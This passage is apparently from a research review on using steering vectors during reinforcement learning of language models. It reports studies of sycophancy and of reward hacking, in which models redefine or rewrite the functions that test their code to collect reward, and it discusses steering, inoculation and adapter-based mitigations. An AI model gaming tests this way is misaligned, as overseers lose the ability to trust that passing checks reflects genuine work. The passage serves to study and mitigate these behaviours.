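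Accuracy on MATH rose by about 9 points whether the model learned to write for experts or for beginners, so neither style can be the reason. A wider range of answers may have given the model more ways to reach a correct one. The comparison doesn't include a model trained using GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sycophancy by adding a misleading statement to each question and pressing the model to agree with it. The original model answered 23.6% of the questions correctly. Ordinary GRPO already rewards resisting the pressure, but many groups of rollouts contained no correct answer, so there was nothing in them to reinforce. Steering some rollouts towards independent reasoning put correct answers into more of the groups. After training, the model answered 64.2% correctly without the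 steering vector, the highest accuracy of the methods compared.

Zhang and colleagues' result is the opposite of what Drake and Eberstadt found in supervised fine-tuning, where steering away from misalignment made a model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt's training text was fixed, so the weights had to compensate for the vector's effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, steering away from sycophancy made the model produce less sycophantic text, which the reward then reinforced. The steering sign that protects a model in one kind of training may therefore be harmful in the other.

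Zhang and colleagues also compare the number of training steps that their method and GRPO with a style reward need, using a simplified problem with a fixed set of possible answers. For large groups, the ratio of the two guaranteed limits is

steps with steering / steps without = λ·Δ / (Δ + γ)

Here Δ is the gap in reward between the best answer and the runner-up, γ measures how strongly steering favours the best answer over the others, and λ is at least 1 and grows when correctness and the wanted behaviour conflict. A useful vector makes γ large and the ratio small. When γ is zero, the ratio equals λ, so an unhelpful vector could make training slower than using no vector. Zhang and colleagues likewise name vector quality as their method's main limitation.

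### Steering to find more correct answers

*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (October 2026) derives its steering vectors from the model's own successes and failures during training, rather than from a behaviour that a person chose. Whenever the model gets a problem right in some rollouts and wrong in others, the method pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and subtracts the incorrect answer's average activation from the correct answer's.

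The method sorts these differences into three clusters and averages each cluster into a unit vector. It repeats this during training and blends each new vector with the old one it most resembles, so that the directions change gradually. Of the eight rollouts for each problem, two are unsteered and two are steered with each vector, which is applied at one layer with a coefficient of 0.5.

The update runs without the vectors, and it weights each token by

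min(cap, p(token without steering) / p(token with steering))

A token that had a 10% chance with the vector and a 2% chance without it counts for only a fifth as much. This limits how strongly the model learns from text it would hardly ever write without the vector.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and tested every version with and without steering at inference. The scores are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

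| Training | No steering at inference | Steering at inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74 | 18.86 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.47 | 25.81 |
| GRPO with steered rollouts | 30.34 | 30.85 |

Steering during training added 4.87 points, while steering the finished model never added more than about half a point. The gain from steering during training depends on the model and the baseline. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, steered rollouts added only 1.87 points. On the small model, Dr.GRPO, a refined version of GRPO, scored 27.73 without steering and 1.34 points more with steered rollouts.

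Much of the benefit doesn't depend on the direction of the vectors. Replacing the learned directions with random ones gave a score of 27.76, and reversing them, so that they point from correct answers towards incorrect ones, gave 27.87. Both scores are nearly halfway between those of ordinary GRPO and the full method, so varied rollouts seem to help in themselves.

The result for reversed vectors is also relevant to preventative steering. The researchers steered most of the rollouts towards the activations of failed answers, and the model still became better at mathematics than it did with ordinary GRPO. Steering a model towards bad behaviour evidently doesn't necessarily teach it that behaviour when the reward penalises it, though the risk is greatest when the reward favours the behaviour.

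Neither of these methods tests preventative steering, in which the developer hopes that the effects of steering won't remain in the weights. With these two methods, the developer hopes that the effects will remain, because Zhang and colleagues' vectors promote wanted behaviour and the exploration vectors help the model find correct answers.

### The missing test of an unwanted trait

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of preventative steering in reinforcement learning. The benchmark *Steering RL Training*, released in December 2025, provides a suitable environment. Qwen3-4B earns a reward for solving programming problems, but it can also get the reward by redefining the function that tests its code, which is a form of reward hacking. The model tried this in 0.09% of its answers before training and succeeded at it in 79% afterwards. The benchmark compares penalizing detected hacks,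 removing them from the training data, and inoculation prompting. Despite the benchmark's title, none of these uses a steering vector. A later version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds medical conversations in which sycophancy earns part of the reward, but it doesn't test steering either.

The benchmark's figures show why preventative steering might backfire. The model writes 16 answers to each problem. At a hacking rate of 0.09%, the chance that a group contains at least one hack is

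1 − 0.9991¹⁶ ≈ 1.4%

If a vector for reward hacking raised the rate of hacking to 10%, about 81% of groups would contain at least one hack for the reward to reinforce, so the model would discover the loophole much sooner. If the vector were strong enough to make every answer a hack, all the rewards would be equal, and the model would learn neither to hack nor to program.

Steering could still help if the model's hacking habit became tied to the vector and disappeared when the vector was removed. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect, and its results are mixed. *Steering RL Training* reports that it gave modest protection, which varied greatly between runs, and reduced coding performance. In other work that Anthropic cites, inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning did mitigate reward hacking. But Riché and colleagues warn that such prompts can lead the model to explore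 the unwanted strategy more.

Kohonen, one of Riché's co-authors, argues that developers shouldn't use inoculation against reward hacking. He notes that in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prompting made the model learn to hack sooner, and the finished model still hacked almost half the time when told not to. He thinks inoculation is better at stopping a bad behavior from spreading to other situations than at removing it where the model learned it. He would instead steer the model's exploration away from hacks.

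A developer could also generate the rollouts without the vector and add it only during the update. This wouldn't make hacks more frequent in the rollouts. However, the model would already be able to produce those hacks without the vector, so the update may do less to make hacking depend on it.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried steering in the direction that Kohonen recommends. They let two small models rewrite the tests for their own code, and found a direction in the activations that stands for taking shortcuts. In one set of runs, they removed the positive part of this direction while the model wrote its rollouts. In another, they left the activations alone and reduced the reward instead:

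r → r − α·max(z, 0)

Here z is how far an answer's shortcut score lies above its group's average, in standard deviations. Reducing the reward suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction, probably because removing the direction makes some hacks rarer but leaves the full reward for any that still occur. Wu and Tang didn't add the shortcut direction, so their comparison doesn't show what preventative steering would have done.

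They also found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the versions before and after, so a vector made in advance should keep its meaning in such a test. Hacking also depended on how much reward honest work could earn. On hard problems, both models stopped hacking after early failures, solved few problems honestly, and then returned to hacking with a better method. On easier problems, one of the models kept solving them honestly. A vector that looked safe on easy problems might therefore fail on hard ones.

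*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers some evidence that making a trait rarer in the rollouts works. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour the model samples, whereas supervised examples teach it directly. The paper's regularisation method, which discourages reward hacking across different prompts, suppressed hacking on coding tasks and kept the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also suppressed hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

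The experiment closest to preventative steering used two adapters instead of a fixed vector. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* trained Qwen3-4B in the environment with the replaceable test function. It set the adapters' starting weights from the difference in activations between hacked and honest solutions, so that one adapter would tend to learn hacking and the other honest work. With both adapters in place, the trained model hacked in 52.9% of answers. Removing the hacking adapter reduced this to 19.5%.

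That is a 63% reduction, but the control reduced hacking almost as much. When the author swapped the adapters' starting directions, the model left after the removal hacked in 22% of answers. The test had only 32 problems, so the gap between 19.5% and 22% is too small to show that the direction mattered. Much of the reduction may come from discarding half of what the model had learned.
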